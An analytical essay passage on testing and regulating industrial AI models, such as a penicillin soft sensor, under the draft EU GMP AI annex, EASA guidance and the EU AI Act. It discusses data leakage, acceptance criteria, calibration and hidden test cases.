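Employees who have seen the test data should not take part in training or validating the same model. If a plant has too few staff for this, employees who have seen the data may take part only together with a colleague who hasn't. This rule is more specific than AMLAS, which leaves the degree of independence to judgement.

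Restricting access to the test set can't prevent leakage through the data themselves. If engineers split overlapping penicillin windows at random, most test windows will have a near-copy in the training data, even if the test set is then locked away. The draft partly addresses this by saying that physical objects used in the final test should not have been used in training or validation, unless the features are independent. This would rule out testing a model on later readings from bearings it was trained on. It is unclear whether a fermentation batch counts as a physical object, but naming batches in the clause would settle this.

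### At least as good as the old process

The draft contains no numerical pass mark. A process expert chooses the acceptance criteria, which can differ between subgroups, and the plant approves them before the test. The only general rule is that the criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The plant must therefore know how well that process works, and Bhandari points out that this means measuring the people who do the job today.

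For the penicillin soft sensor, the result depends on the metric. Without the sensor, operators rely on a laboratory value that is between 4 and 16 hours old. Near the harvest, the concentration rises by about 0.095 g/L per hour, so the laboratory value is 0.4 to 1.5 g/L too low, with an average error of 0.95 g/L. A soft sensor with a mean absolute error of 0.9 g/L would pass on that metric.

But while a batch's concentration is rising, an old value is never too high, apart from assay errors. If the metric is the share of batches over-read by more than 2 g/L, the old process has almost no such batches. A soft sensor that over-reads in 1% of batches would fail, although the harvest example allowed 5%. The "no decrease" rule is therefore too lenient with one metric and too strict with the other, and the plant has to analyse the possible harm to choose the metric.

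The draft lists accuracy as an example metric for classifiers, but accuracy can mislead in the same way. Only about 1% of the boards in the circuit-board study were truly defective, so a model that released every board would be about 99% accurate and miss every defect. Separate criteria for "accept" and "reject", which the draft gives as possible subgroups, would reveal this failure.

### Confidence scores and human review

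Under the draft, the system should log the model's confidence in each test prediction where applicable. The plant should set a threshold and consider an "undecided" output when confidence is very low. But the draft doesn't require anyone to check whether the confidence scores match the model's actual accuracy. A classifier that reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time could meet these clauses. Checking would take little extra work, since the test already provides the scores and the true answers.

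A plant may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. In return, it has to define that person's responsibility, monitor their performance as it would any other manual process and keep records. For critical processes, someone may have to check every output. In the harvest example, a plant that tests its soft sensor less because operators check the estimate would have to monitor how well they check it. The packaging case shows the risk of relying on such checks, because qualified people approved every wrong rating.

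### Why the annex is still a draft

AI in medicine production has so far come under Annex 11, the guideline on computerised systems. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, Annex 11 was last substantively updated in 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind. EMA's inspectors were revising it when they decided to write a separate annex on AI. The public consultation ran from July to 7 October 2025 and produced about 1,300 comments, and in February EMA (2026) still expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations*, from an industry conference, that the drafters had finished reviewing the comments by April.

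The most prominent dispute is about which models to allow. Many commenters wanted the rules to depend on the risk of each use instead of excluding whole types of model. Experts gave evidence on this at a workshop on 30 June 2026, announced in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, and the drafting group reviewed it in a closed session the next day. EMA had asked the experts, among other things, how plants could validate adaptive models and whether some decisions are so critical that no safeguards would be enough.

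In Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said the drafters would decide whether to base the rules on a model's effect on product quality and patients instead of on whether it is deterministic. Basing them on effect could also allow adaptive prediction intervals. Publication has been delayed. EMA's minutes of a June meeting (2026) give early 2027 as the planned date, and Pharmaceutical Online confirmed on 4 November 2026 that the annex was still a draft.

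### From guidance to rules in aviation

EASA states in its concept paper that the document isn't definitive or detailed guidance and that following it doesn't guarantee approval. EASA may still refer to the paper when setting the conditions for certifying a particular product, which can give it force in that project.

Stefani and colleagues write that the guidance "mandates" complete coverage of the ODD, which overstates its legal force. They cite two objectives, DM-08 and LM-16, and read them as requiring representative data and complete verification across all operating conditions. They point out that nobody has determined how an applicant should demonstrate that completeness. EASA planned to fill in such details from research projects such as MLEAP, from its experience with certification and from industry standards, including ARP6983/ED-324, which the aviation bodies SAE and EUROCAE were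 writing together. But MLEAP left an absolute measure of completeness as an open problem.

EASA has since begun to turn the paper into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, set out first a general framework that responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, then generic ways of complying, and then adaptations for particular areas of aviation. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, as the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) announced, and planned a second for 2026.

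The first proposal includes "acceptable means of compliance". In EU aviation law, these are standard ways to meet a requirement, and an applicant may use another method if it shows that the method also meets the requirement. This approach would suit industrial models too. For example, a GMP guideline could name a test on the latest batches as the standard method and let a plant use a different split if it shows that its process is stable.

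### Is a penicillin soft sensor high-risk?

The AI Act's main requirements apply only to high-risk systems. For these, Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Under Article 10, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as complete and free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics used and signed test reports.

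A completed Industrial AI Robustness Card would fit under these headings, but so would a much weaker file with a random split, a test with mild sensor noise and nothing on calibration. The Act sets no numerical thresholds that would show the weaker file to be insufficient.

Windmann and colleagues consider it very likely that a soft sensor in pharmaceutical production would be high-risk, but the text of the Act doesn't support this as a general rule. Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an independent body to assess the product. These laws cover machinery, pressure equipment and medical devices, among others, but not medicines. The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. The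 closest industrial use on that list is as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

A soft sensor that helps operators choose when to harvest penicillin fits neither route. A model at the same plant could fit one if it were a safety component of a pressure vessel that needs an outside assessment. Annex III directly covers a model that protects a gas network from dangerous pressures.

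IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) gives the current dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The dates were moved partly because of delays in writing the harmonised European standards. Once the EU has published the reference of such a standard, a provider who follows it can presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

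Other standards are voluntary or written for other industries. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. The ISO/IEC project TS 22440 is more relevant to process plants because it covers AI in functional safety, which includes automatic shutdown systems.

### Should a rule fix the list?

At the February meeting that EMA summarised, regulators said that very detailed rules may not be feasible because many questions depend on context. They were replying to industry associations, which had asked for practical guidance with templates, checklists and examples of evidence, and for lighter requirements for low-risk uses and small companies.

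The case for a prescribed list is strongest where buyers and inspectors would otherwise depend on the supplier's choices. A rule could require every vendor to test against the same pH drift, which would make their results comparable and leave them less room to choose favourable tests. A prescribed list would also make audits easier, because when a plant submits a free-form argument, the inspector has to know the process well enough to notice what the plant left out.

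But once developers know the tests, they can build models that pass them without working better in a plant. If a rule required a test with the exact pH drift in the penicillin simulator, which begins at about hour 50, a vendor could train its soft sensor to ignore pH from then on. The sensor would pass the test but might still fail when a real probe drifts earlier in the batch.

Repeated attempts can have the same effect without any intention to cheat. A model that over-reads in 5% of batches has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-batch test. If developers submit 20 equally poor versions with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Real versions tend to fail on the same batches, which lowers this figure, but the plant still can't treat the one pass as if it came from a single attempt. An inspector would see the repeated attempts in the record of test-data use that the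 PIC/S draft requires, but the draft doesn't limit their number.

Another objection is the cost of gathering the evidence. The 236 batches for four subgroups may be reasonable for a model that decides whether a medicine is fit for patients, but they would be far too many for one that helps schedule the cleaning crew. A plant given the same list for both would probably give up the second model or fill in the form without much thought. Cuddy, an inspector, describes a similar problem with Annex 1, the GMP guideline on sterile products, where companies run into difficulty if they treat requirements as "isolated checklist items". Cuddy was discussing a different annex, but a fixed list for AI invites the same habit.

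A pass mark would be the worst thing for a rule to prescribe, because the regulator can't set a sensible limit without knowing what operators do with the estimate. In the harvest example, a limit of 1 g/L on the average error would reject a soft sensor that always reads 1.2 g/L too low, even though this error is harmless because operators would only wait longer than necessary. The same limit would accept a sensor that is usually accurate but reads 3 g/L too high in one batch in ten.

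### Fixed headings, local thresholds and hidden cases

These objections mainly concern fixed test cases and pass marks, but a rule can prescribe the kinds of evidence without fixing either. The draft annex already partly does this. It requires a description of the inputs, independent test data and acceptance criteria for every critical model, but leaves the figures to a process expert.

The expert usually works for the company that wants to use the model, so the criteria may be too lenient. Approving the criteria before the test stops the plant from lowering them after a bad result, but not from setting them low at the start. An inspector should therefore ask how the plant derived each threshold from the harm it wants to prevent. The plant in the harvest example could show this derivation step by step.

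The amount of evidence can also depend on the risk. EASA adjusts its objectives to how critical an application is, and activities under the draft annex depend on the risk to patients, product quality and data. For the cleaning schedule, a short test on last month's batches might be enough. The plant would still have to record why a wrong prediction does little harm, so that someone reviews the decision if the plant later uses the same model for the harvest.

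To make it harder to tune a model to the test, the rule could state the kind of fault and its range but keep the exact cases secret. For the pH probe, it might specify drifts of up to 0.2 in either direction, starting at any hour. After the vendor delivers the final model, someone outside the development team would draw the drift sizes and starting times at random and run the test. The vendor could still prepare for pH drift in general, which is what the plant's operators want.

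This person could be a colleague in the quality department, the customer or an outside laboratory. A colleague is the cheapest choice but the least independent. A small plant with two data specialists may only be able to afford the draft's option of working in pairs, but the one who knows the test data can still unintentionally influence the other. Several plants could instead pay a laboratory to hold test batches from all of them. The laboratory would have to report results for each plant separately, and it would need new batches regularly because vendors learn something about the hidden data from every result.
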